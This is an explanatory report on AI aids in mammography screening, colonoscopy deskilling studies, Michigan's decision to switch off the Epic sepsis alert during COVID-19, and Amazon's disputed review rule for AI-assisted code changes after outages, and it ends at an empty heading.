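*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in Norway's screening programme, the version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If a radiologist's catch rate on the other 13% fell by 32 percentage points, as in the British experiment, her overall catch rate would fall by about 4 points. A 5-point improvement on the cancers with the top score would make up for that. This is only an illustration,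 since the two studies used different software and a score below 10 doesn't mean that the software marked nothing. But it shows how an aid can make radiologists much worse at finding some cancers and still raise the total found.

With sorting, two people also still read the examinations that contain most of the cancers. If the Norwegian share applied to MASAI's control group, the top-scoring examinations would contain about 38 detectable cancers per 1,000, and the rest fewer than one per 1,000. The two readers might also find more of the cancers in the top-scoring group, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common.

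The radiologist who reads the low-scoring examinations alone has a harder task. Cancers are even rarer in these examinations than in ordinary screening, the low score suggests that nothing is wrong, and no colleague will read the images after her. A fall in the share of cancers she catches could go unnoticed in the overall result, because these examinations contain only a small share of the detectable cancers. To find out, researchers would need to report missed cancers separately for low and high scores.

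### From one trial to routine use

Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may consider adopting AI-supported screening. At the time, MASAI was the only randomised trial of such screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

Germany's screening programme had already put AI into routine use at some sites, while keeping two human readers. Radiologists there chose when to use the AI viewer, sometimes after seeing the software's prediction, so the examinations read with and without it weren't directly comparable. The researchers had to adjust their analysis for this. Randomly choosing which examinations or sites got the tool first would avoid the problem.

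A UK trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites will test whether software can replace the second human reader before the country decides whether to make that change, as Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. The trial goes further than MASAI, which kept two readers for the examinations with the highest scores.

A programme can also add AI without removing a human reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and the AI acted as a third reader. If its score was high enough, the examination went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this study and tests a similar arrangement in Germany. The AI can't influence the first two readings, so a cancer it misses is as likely to be detected as before, at least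 until the meeting. But the arrangement doesn't save reading time, and saving time is the main reason many programmes want AI.

It is still unclear whether using AI leads to overdiagnosis. The expert panel argues in its position paper that the extra cancers found in MASAI were a real benefit, because most were small, invasive and hadn't spread to the lymph nodes. In the interim analysis, however, 22 of the 41 extra cancers were "in situ", meaning that they hadn't yet invaded the surrounding tissue, and some never do. Lehman and colleagues had also found that radiologists with CAD detected more in situ cancers but no more invasive ones. Following both MASAI groups through later screenings would help answer the question. If AI only found cancers earlier, radiologists should find more cancers in the control group at the next screening, bringing the two groups' totals closer together.

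The result may also not hold in other countries. Sweden invites most women every 1.5 to 2 years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and a missed tumour has more time to grow in a programme with longer gaps between screenings. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too*, breast radiologist Pesapane (2026) says that the AI's performance depends on the population and the equipment, and can decline without visible signs. He advises radiologists to record every disagreement with the AI.

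The software has also changed. In the Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% with the version used in MASAI. But it gave the top score to 44.5% of interval cancers, about the same as the older version's 45.0%. The update was therefore better at recognising cancers that radiologists already found, but not those they had missed. Another trial like MASAI would take years, so programmes need a quicker way to check each update.

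Interval cancers can take up to two years to appear, which is too long for this. A programme could give a random sample of low-scoring examinations a second reader, but that would find few missed cancers. On the rough figures above, 10,000 such examinations would contain about seven detectable cancers, and the first reader would probably catch most of them. Slowly adding old mammograms with known cancers, as Evans and colleagues did, would test the lone readers much sooner.

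A programme should also decide how it would return to double reading if the software failed. MASAI's AI group needed about 111 readings per 100 examinations. Double reading needs 200, about 80% more. A programme that had employed fewer radiologists because of the lower workload couldn't make this change quickly, and the remaining radiologists would have to read without software they had become used to.

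## Colonoscopy: what happens to detection without the aid

Colonoscopy provides the best direct evidence on how doctors perform without an AI aid they are used to. In this procedure, a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a flexible camera through the colon, looks for growths called polyps and removes them. Some polyps, known as adenomas, can turn into cancer, so removing them can prevent it.

Rosenbluth explains in *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?* that the aid analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether the box shows a real polyp and whether to remove it. She also controls what the camera shows, so the software can't mark a polyp behind a fold that she never brings into view.

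*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) reports that endoscopists miss about 22% to 26% of adenomas. Measuring this miss rate requires examining the same patient twice, so hospitals normally track the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate depends on how many patients have adenomas, and it counts a colonoscopy the same whether the doctor finds one of four adenomas or all four, so it doesn't measure the share of adenomas found. It is still a useful measure of quality, because patients of doctors with higher detection rates are less likely to develop colorectal cancer later.

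### The Polish study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years' experience. The centres introduced an AI aid in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment then automatically switched the aid on for some days and off for others, and the doctors used it in about half of the procedures.

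The team compared 795 procedures from the three months before the aid arrived with 648 that the same doctors did on days without it in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 procedures after the aid arrived, while the doctors were getting used to it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the team adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four of the doctors improved.

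The study shows how doctors performed without the aid while they had part-time access to it, not after permanent removal. The centres still had the aid, and a doctor who worked without it one day might have it again the next. News reports often described the result as what happens when doctors lose the aid. Fortune (2025) reported that the doctors found less after "having said tools taken away", and Rosenbluth used similar words. The Polish team itself later wrote of a fall "once AI was withdrawn".

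Permanently removing the aid could have a smaller or larger effect. The effect could be smaller because a doctor who expects the aid back tomorrow may concentrate less today, and might recover once she knows it is gone for good. It could be larger for doctors who had used the aid every day, because they would have had less practice without it than the Polish doctors, who still did about half of their procedures unaided.

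On days with the aid, the detection rate was 25.3%, which was 3 points higher than on unaided days in the same period but 3 points lower than before the aid arrived. Neither difference is statistically significant, but together they show that whether the aid appears to raise or lower detection depends on the baseline. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the aid's benefit if regular use had already made the doctors in those trials worse at unaided work.

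### Other explanations for the fall

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The extra procedures probably replaced screening examinations that the study hadn't counted, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less than this. Busier doctors might still have examined each patient less carefully, but the team had no data on how long they spent looking for polyps, which would have helped to test this explanation.

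The change in patients may matter more. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but 14.8% of younger ones, and the median age fell from 62 to 59 after the aid arrived. The study adjusted for age using only these two broad groups. The team also didn't know why 37% of the patients were having a colonoscopy, so it couldn't fully check whether patients from the waiting lists were at lower risk. But the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised the detection rate.

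The centre with the highest detection rate before the aid, 39.7%, also had the largest fall, at 12.1 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why this centre's rate fell more than the others'. It would explain the fall in the overall average only if the centres' combined rate had also been unusually high in the three months before the aid arrived.

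The fall may also have been mostly in less dangerous growths. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per procedure). But these growths are rare, and the confidence interval allows for a rise or fall of nearly half.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of doctors who never received the aid. Days with AI were chosen at random, but every centre started using it at about the same time, so anything else that changed that winter could also have contributed to the fall. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

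### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked first without the aid, then with it, and then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having previously done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

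The team measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure doesn't require a laboratory to confirm the polyp is an adenoma, but doctors estimate size by eye and may get it wrong.

| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After removal | Odds ratio, after against before (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |
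| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

The inexperienced doctors found significantly more polyps with the aid, while the experienced doctors showed no clear change. After the aid was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw no gain or loss of skill.

"No deskilling observed" is a weaker claim than "no deskilling". An odds ratio compares the odds of finding a polyp, which are the rate divided by one minus the rate. For the experienced doctors, the lower end of the confidence interval can be converted back into a rate as follows:

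odds before the aid: 0.283 ÷ 0.717 = 0.395

lowest odds after removal: 0.76 × 0.395 = 0.300

lowest rate after removal: 0.300 ÷ 1.300 = 23%

The data are therefore still consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland, or a rise to about 31%. For the inexperienced doctors, the same calculation gives a range of about 27% to 39%.

The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept little of their improvement after the aid was removed. They found polyps in 36.3% of procedures, up from 31.9% before the aid, but most of that increase comes from a change in which doctors did the work. In the final phase, four of the seven doctors did 420 of the 476 procedures. Those four already had a higher rate before the aid, at 37.5%, and their rate in the final phase was 38.8%. The odds ratio of 1.03, which takes the change in doctors into account, is close to no change.

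However, that ratio doesn't adjust for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors' patients were older in the final phase than in the first (median age 61 versus 56), and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease (15.1% versus 25.8%). Doctors find more polyps in older patients and fewer in those with this disease, so an unchanged rate could hide some loss of skill. Ordinary learning could also hide a loss, because these doctors' procedures in the final phase took place an average of 17 months after those in the first, and the doctors might have improved over that time even without the aid.

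A brief fall in detection would also be hard to see. The experienced doctors' procedures in the final phase took place, on average, about four months after those with the aid. If the doctors did worse for a few weeks after losing the aid and then recovered, the average for the whole phase could look normal.

### Why the results differ

| | Polish study | Norwegian trial |
|---|---|---|
| Access when doctors worked unaided | On some days, off on others | Removed |
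| Doctors | 19, all experienced | 13, of whom six were experienced |
| Measure | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Comparison group without the aid | None | None |
| Result without the aid | A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may disappear once the aid is gone. This fits both results, but neither study followed doctors from part-time access to permanent removal.

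The results may also differ because the studies measured different things. The Norwegian trial counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, while the Polish study counted adenomas of any size and found no change in advanced ones. Doctors may get worse at finding tiny growths but not larger ones. It's also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the aid. They found no more polyps with it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked using it. If so, they had little reason to lose skill, and their results may not apply to doctors who depend on the aid.

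The difference may also be partly due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for experienced doctors, 0.53 to 0.89 in Poland and 0.76 to 1.12 in Norway, overlap, so an odds ratio of 0.8, for example, would fit both.

In a third study, from Japan, doctors' detection rates without the aid didn't decline over three years in which they also used it. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this "a reassuring signal". But the study has a similar problem. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may naturally improve over such a long period, which could hide any harm from the aid.

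### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. To separate the explanations above, a trial would need to randomise doctors or centres, not just days. All the doctors should start with several months of unaided work. One group could then continue without the aid, another could have it on alternate days, and a third could use it every day for several months and then lose it. The group that never has the aid would show the effects of learning, workload and changes in the patients.

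Researchers should also measure unaided performance at the same times in every group, including the first weeks after the aid is removed. They could add a test using recorded colonoscopies that contain known polyps. Every doctor would see the same polyps, although the recordings wouldn't test how well doctors move the camera.

The sample-size formula from the section on police reports shows that a trial would need at least about 820 procedures per group to detect a fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, and at least about 3,400 to detect a fall half as large. The existing studies had 13 and 19 doctors, too few to divide into three groups with much confidence. A trial meant to show that an aid does no serious harm to unaided skill should use a non-inferiority design.

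### Why guideline panels disagreed

In 2025, expert panels disagreed on whether doctors should use the aid. A guideline panel for the medical journal BMJ recommended against routine use (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025). The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation either way (*Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*). The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) recommended the aid for screening and for follow-up of patients who had already had polyps (*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, 2025).

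AGA, BMJ and ESGE had largely the same evidence. The AGA and BMJ panels collaborated on the evidence review, according to The Hospitalist (2025), and ESGE used the BMJ panel's results. All three drew on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients, in which the aid raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. None of the trials measured whether fewer patients developed cancer or died of it, so the panels relied on a computer model to estimate this.

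For every 10,000 patients, the model predicted 71 colorectal cancers over ten years with the aid and 82 without it. It predicted 13 deaths from the disease with the aid and 15 without it. But with the aid, 635 more patients would need follow-up colonoscopies, or about 58 for each cancer prevented.

Even the predicted benefit is uncertain. The model assumes that raising the detection rate reduces cancer as much as comparisons between doctors with high and low rates suggest. Doctors with high rates may also be better at finding large, dangerous growths, whereas the aid mostly helps doctors find small ones. In the 44 trials, doctors found advanced growths in 11.5% of patients without the aid and only 12.7% with it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (Puig and Pellisé, 2026) describes two trials in people whose stool tests had shown blood, who are more likely than usual to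 have advanced growths. With the aid, doctors in these trials found more small growths but found advanced ones no more often.

The panels weighed this small, uncertain benefit differently against the burden of more procedures, anxiety and unnecessary treatment. ESGE's panel members voted on whether most well-informed patients would want the aid. They chose between two prepared statements, a yes that gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer and a no that gave more weight to avoiding the burdens. Thirteen voted for the aid and six against, so four changed votes would have reversed the recommendation.

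That choice depended on a guess about patients. According to the ESGE statement, the BMJ panel had found no relevant studies of patients' preferences about the aid, so both panels inferred what most people would want. The AGA's panel did have surveys of patients and doctors, according to Patient Care's *AGA Issues Guideline on AI Technology in Colonoscopy* (2025). It declined to choose, citing "very low certainty of evidence" and a "close tradeoff", as Healio's *AGA stuck in neutral on AI-assisted colonoscopy guidance; ‘close tradeoff’ of cost/benefit* (2025) reports.

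The panels disagree less than they seem to. ESGE called its recommendation weak, meaning that doctors and patients may reasonably decide either way. The recommendation also didn't cover patients with symptoms, whom the BMJ panel included. Better evidence on cancer and patients' preferences could lead the panels to agree. But ESGE didn't include how well doctors work without the aid among the outcomes it considered, and the Polish study appeared after all three panels had given their advice. A hospital that follows any of these guidelines still has to find out for itself what would happen if it switched the aid off.

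### Preparing to withdraw the aid

A hospital should measure unaided detection before it gives doctors the aid, because it can't measure that baseline later. A manager at one of the Polish centres deciding in March 2022 whether to keep the aid could compare days with and without it, and would expect withdrawal to lower detection by about 3 percentage points. But unaided detection had earlier been 28.4%, so the aid may have temporarily lowered unaided performance, in which case withdrawal would restore it. If workload or different patients had caused the fall, withdrawal would not reverse it. To judge which explanation was right, she would also need records of the doctors' workload and patients for both periods, and ideally data from a similar centre without the aid.

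After granting access, the hospital should keep measuring performance both with and without the aid. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend reporting the two separately. They also recommend regular periods of routine work or simulation with the aid switched off, to maintain doctors' unaided skills.

Unaided practice alone may not prevent deskilling. The Polish doctors did 47% of their procedures without the aid, far more than most hospitals would schedule as practice, and their detection rate still fell. If the aid caused that fall, doctors may also need feedback on what they miss, or some other way to stay attentive. Regular unaided work would still help hospitals measure skill, because it would show a decline before the hospital had to withdraw the aid or lost it suddenly. Simulation lets doctors practice without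 any patient having to go without the aid, and some health systems have invested in it, according to Rosenbluth.

Trainees need a different plan because they may never develop the skill, which some doctors call "never-skilling". The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 39.5% of procedures with the aid but showed no clear lasting improvement after its removal. A hospital that withdraws an aid from trainees should therefore expect detection to fall, even if nobody has lost any skill. It could supervise trainees more closely after the withdrawal, and require them to complete a minimum number of unaided procedures before they first receive the aid. ESGE has since published a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which sets out what doctors should do before they adopt AI and how they should maintain their competence afterwards.

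After withdrawing the aid, the hospital should compare detection with the most recent aided results to see what patients have lost. It should also compare detection with the original unaided baseline, because a fall below that may indicate deskilling. It should assess the first weeks separately from later months, because a temporary fall might need only extra supervision, while a lasting one might justify retraining or restoring the aid.

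These comparisons work better for a whole department than for one doctor. If a doctor finds adenomas in 28 of 100 unaided procedures, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points either way, which is larger than the fall in Poland. A department with ten such doctors has a margin of about 3 points, or somewhat more if the doctors differ widely. To judge one doctor, a hospital would need many more procedures or a test with recorded polyps.

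## A hospital sepsis alert switched off when its data changed

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to decide during an emergency whether to switch off software that warned staff of possible sepsis. The warnings had multiplied when COVID-19 patients arrived.

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. One in three patients who die in a hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But doctors often can't tell early on whether a patient has sepsis or something else.

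Epic Systems, a large supplier of medical record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert. After an alert, somebody has to assess the patient and decide whether to order tests, start antibiotics and fluids, or dismiss the alert. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes a different model used in children's emergency departments, where an alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle".

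### The decision in April 2020

Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's Clinical Intelligence Committee, recalled that nurses reported alerts "at levels that felt untenable" (Piatek, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). The committee had the alerts switched off between three and four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine that Singh co-wrote, gives the committee's reasoning. It describes the alerts as spurious and explains that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, but gives no figures for how often the alerts were wrong. The published evidence for the decision therefore consists of the nurses' reports and later counts of alerts, and it comes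 from people connected with the decision.

### Dataset shift and alert fatigue

Dataset shift occurs when a model performs worse because the data it now receives differ from the data its developers used. This can happen even if the model stays the same. In the invented example below, the model flags 60% of patients with sepsis, 60% of those with a fever from another cause, and 5% of everyone else.

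| | Ordinary week | Pandemic week |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 50 |
| Patients with fever from another cause | 50 | 200 |
| Other patients | 900 | 400 |
| True alerts | 30 | 30 |
| False alerts | 75 | 140 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 29% | 18% |

The model's catch rate is still 60%, but its false alarm rate has risen from 8% to 23%. Suppose the staff have time to assess only 105 alerts a week, the number they used to receive, and can't tell which of the 170 are most urgent. They will reach about 19 of the 30 patients with true alerts, so alerts now lead them to 37% of the sepsis cases instead of 60%.

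This calculation assumes that staff give equal weight to every alert they assess. Alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alerts after seeing many false ones, would reduce the number further.

Dataset shift can also make a model miss more cases. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* examined a sepsis model built on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010. Among 100 patients from 2017 to 2019, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would raise seven more false alerts and miss one more sepsis case than its earlier performance implied. Shift can happen even without new patients. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly got worse when the hospital switched to data software that recorded the same measurements slightly differently.

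### Alerts at 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted how many alerts the model would generate at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. They compared the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case in each of four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, partly because they had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

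The cancellations explain only part of the increase in the share of patients who triggered alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered one, their absence would have raised the share only to 14% (953 of 6,634). The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker, or whose illness resembled sepsis in the data.

The study didn't check which alerts were right, so it can't separate these explanations. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so many alerts may have identified people in real danger. But a correct alert could prompt the wrong treatment, because hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections, and antibiotics don't work against a virus.

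### The model before the pandemic

The model had performed poorly even before its data changed. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Wong and other Michigan researchers, covers 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The researchers excluded patients whose care teams could already receive alerts, so the results reflect only the model's performance.

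At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of the 2,552 with sepsis. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case. Staff had often found the case already. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics, which is one for every 38 patients flagged.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. The company had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, while the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Singh attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened,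 so the model was partly predicting what clinicians already suspected.

*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports a later evaluation of 77,000 adults at Michigan that supported this explanation. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment began. A hospital that had tested the model this way before granting access would have had good reason not to use it, even without a pandemic.

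### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can train on their own patients' data. That should help because the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions on the same patients at four health systems. The new version was better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they set each health system's threshold to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14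 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting.

Michigan had the weakest results, and even those results leave out some of its patients. The new version gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases met the sepsis criteria before a reliable score was available. If those cases count as missed, the catch rate falls from 60% to about 42%. The study may also overstate the model's performance, because it defined sepsis partly by orders for antibiotics and cultures, and an alert can prompt those orders.

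A silent run avoids that problem. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version for more than five months at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases, a median of 3.4 hours in advance. But it flagged 21% of all visits, and only about one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. The team concluded that the new version, unlike the old one, didn't do significantly worse when they counted only predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis. But when they used an order for a lactate test as the first sign of suspicion, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

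False alerts look more common when researchers count them as staff experience them. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the version without local training at three hospitals. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they checked each hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

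Researchers disagree about what to do with repeated alerts. Wong's team recommends temporarily silencing them to reduce the burden. But when Tuttle's team simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger false alerts first, and the silence after a false alert can block a later correct one.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review that found an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. Those results are still relevant to the more than 100 organisations that were using the first version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the second.

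### Two reasons to switch an alert off

Finlayson and colleagues say the decision was justified because the tool got worse. The nurses' complaint supports a different reason, which is that staff could no longer tell good alerts from bad. Either problem can occur without the other. A model can miss more cases without producing more alerts, and nobody on the ward will notice. A wave of very sick patients can trigger so many accurate alerts that staff can't answer them all.

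The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Retraining may help a model that has become less accurate. If staff are overloaded, the hospital could add people, limit alerts to certain wards or raise the threshold, though a higher threshold would miss more cases. Michigan had stronger evidence of overload than of a fall in accuracy. Overload was still a reasonable basis for a pause, since alerts that nobody has time to assess don't protect patients and can distract staff from those who need help.

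But neither the letter nor the alert study shows how many sepsis cases staff missed or treated late after the alerts stopped. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that, across 18 studies, alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Michigan may have lost much less by stopping its alerts, because its model had found few untreated patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that Epic's model reduces deaths, and it was a before-and-after comparison with a high risk of bias.

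A hospital can estimate how much pausing its alerts delays treatment if it keeps calculating scores without showing them. It can then compare how long patients who would have triggered an alert wait for antibiotics during the pause with how long such patients waited before it. In a pandemic, it would also need figures from similar hospitals that kept their alerts on, because the pandemic could itself delay treatment.

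### Writing a switch-off rule in advance

A hospital should decide before an emergency what it will monitor. The share of patients with an alert can reveal a change in the data, while the number of alerts per nurse measures workload. In the 24-hospital study, that share had risen from about 9% to 15% in the third week after the first COVID-19 case, but the total number of alerts was only 13% above its earlier average. A hospital that watched only the total could have missed the change for another week. Hospitals should also track how many alerts staff answer promptly, since they can't easily test staff with fictional patients the way airports do with fictional guns.

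The rule also needs a threshold. The average share had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the pandemic, so 13% might have been a sensible trigger, although a single hospital's figures would vary more. Crossing the threshold should prompt an urgent review rather than an automatic switch-off, because the extra alerts could reflect a real outbreak of sepsis.

Reviewers may not be able to establish the tool's accuracy quickly. By the sample-size formula in the section on police reports, detecting a fall from 12% to 6% in the share of correct alerts takes about 350 alerts from each period. At the pandemic rate, an average hospital in the study would have needed about six days to collect 350 alerts, plus time to confirm the diagnoses. If staff can't keep up with the alerts in the meantime, that alone may justify pausing the tool.

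Somebody must have the authority to suspend an alert. At Michigan a committee had it, but a committee may not meet in time, so the hospital should name a person on duty who can pause alerts the same day and have the committee review the decision afterwards. In some settings, suspending use is also a legal duty. Finlayson and colleagues recommend giving clinicians an easy way to report problems and telling them what happened after they do. Without a way to report problems, the nurses' complaints might never have reached Singh's committee.

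The fallback has to work under the conditions that made the tool fail. Older warning systems used simple rules based on signs such as temperature and heart rate, and COVID-19 would have triggered many of those rules too. Scheduled bedside checks by nurses are a better fallback if the hospital has enough staff and they have stayed practiced at recognizing sepsis without the alert.

Finally, the hospital needs a test for switching the tool back on. At Michigan, the first version of the model was triggering alerts again before the second version replaced it in November 2024. The Michigan researchers don't report when the alerts resumed or what test the model had to pass.

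A silent run is the obvious test, but how long it takes depends on how many sepsis cases the hospital sees. Estimating a 60% catch rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 370 cases. Michigan would see that many in about five weeks at the rate in the 2026 study, while the two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study would together need about 20 months. Small hospitals would have to pool their data or accept a less precise estimate. A silent run also can't test whether nurses can handle the alerts, so the hospital should restore them on one or two wards first and measure how staff respond.

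## Software at Amazon: restricting AI-assisted changes after outages

In March 2026, after outages on its shopping site, Amazon reportedly decided that junior and mid-level staff would need a more senior engineer to approve any change they had made with AI. The reported rule was milder than the Michigan hospital's decision to switch its tool off, because engineers would keep their AI coding tools. Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

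### What the two sides agree on

The Financial Times, which had seen a briefing note for a meeting on 10 March, published the first report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. In it, senior vice-president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers require sign-off from more senior colleagues for such changes. That wording doesn't make clear whether the rule was new. A version of the article from Ars Technica, copied on SoylentNews (2026), has "will now require", and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* also presented the rule as new.

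Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

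*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the internal meeting document, and that someone had deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The deletion could have corrected a mistake or removed an embarrassing finding. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems in an approval tool and get two people to review it.

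Both sides accept that the outages and the meeting happened, and that wrong advice from an AI tool played a part in one incident. The reset is compatible with Amazon's denial, because it reportedly covered all changes to those systems, with or without AI. But the public evidence doesn't settle whether the seniority rule was ever in force. Some later accounts leave out the dispute. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* presents the extra senior reviews as fact, and *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states as fact that AI-assisted changes caused the outages.

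Amazon still supports AI coding. In October, Terkowitz (2026) published a memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, urging every engineer to use AI in daily work. Terkowitz describes AI usage and counts of code changes and reviews as deeply flawed measures, and recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes.

The figures NDTV relays give some reason to prefer the broader rule. Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March, to which its AI tool Q contributed. It lost 6.3 million in another on 5 March, after somebody deployed a change without the formal documentation and approval process. A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes could have prevented the second outage only if that change also involved AI and the person who skipped the existing process had followed the new rule.

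### What evidence would justify the rule

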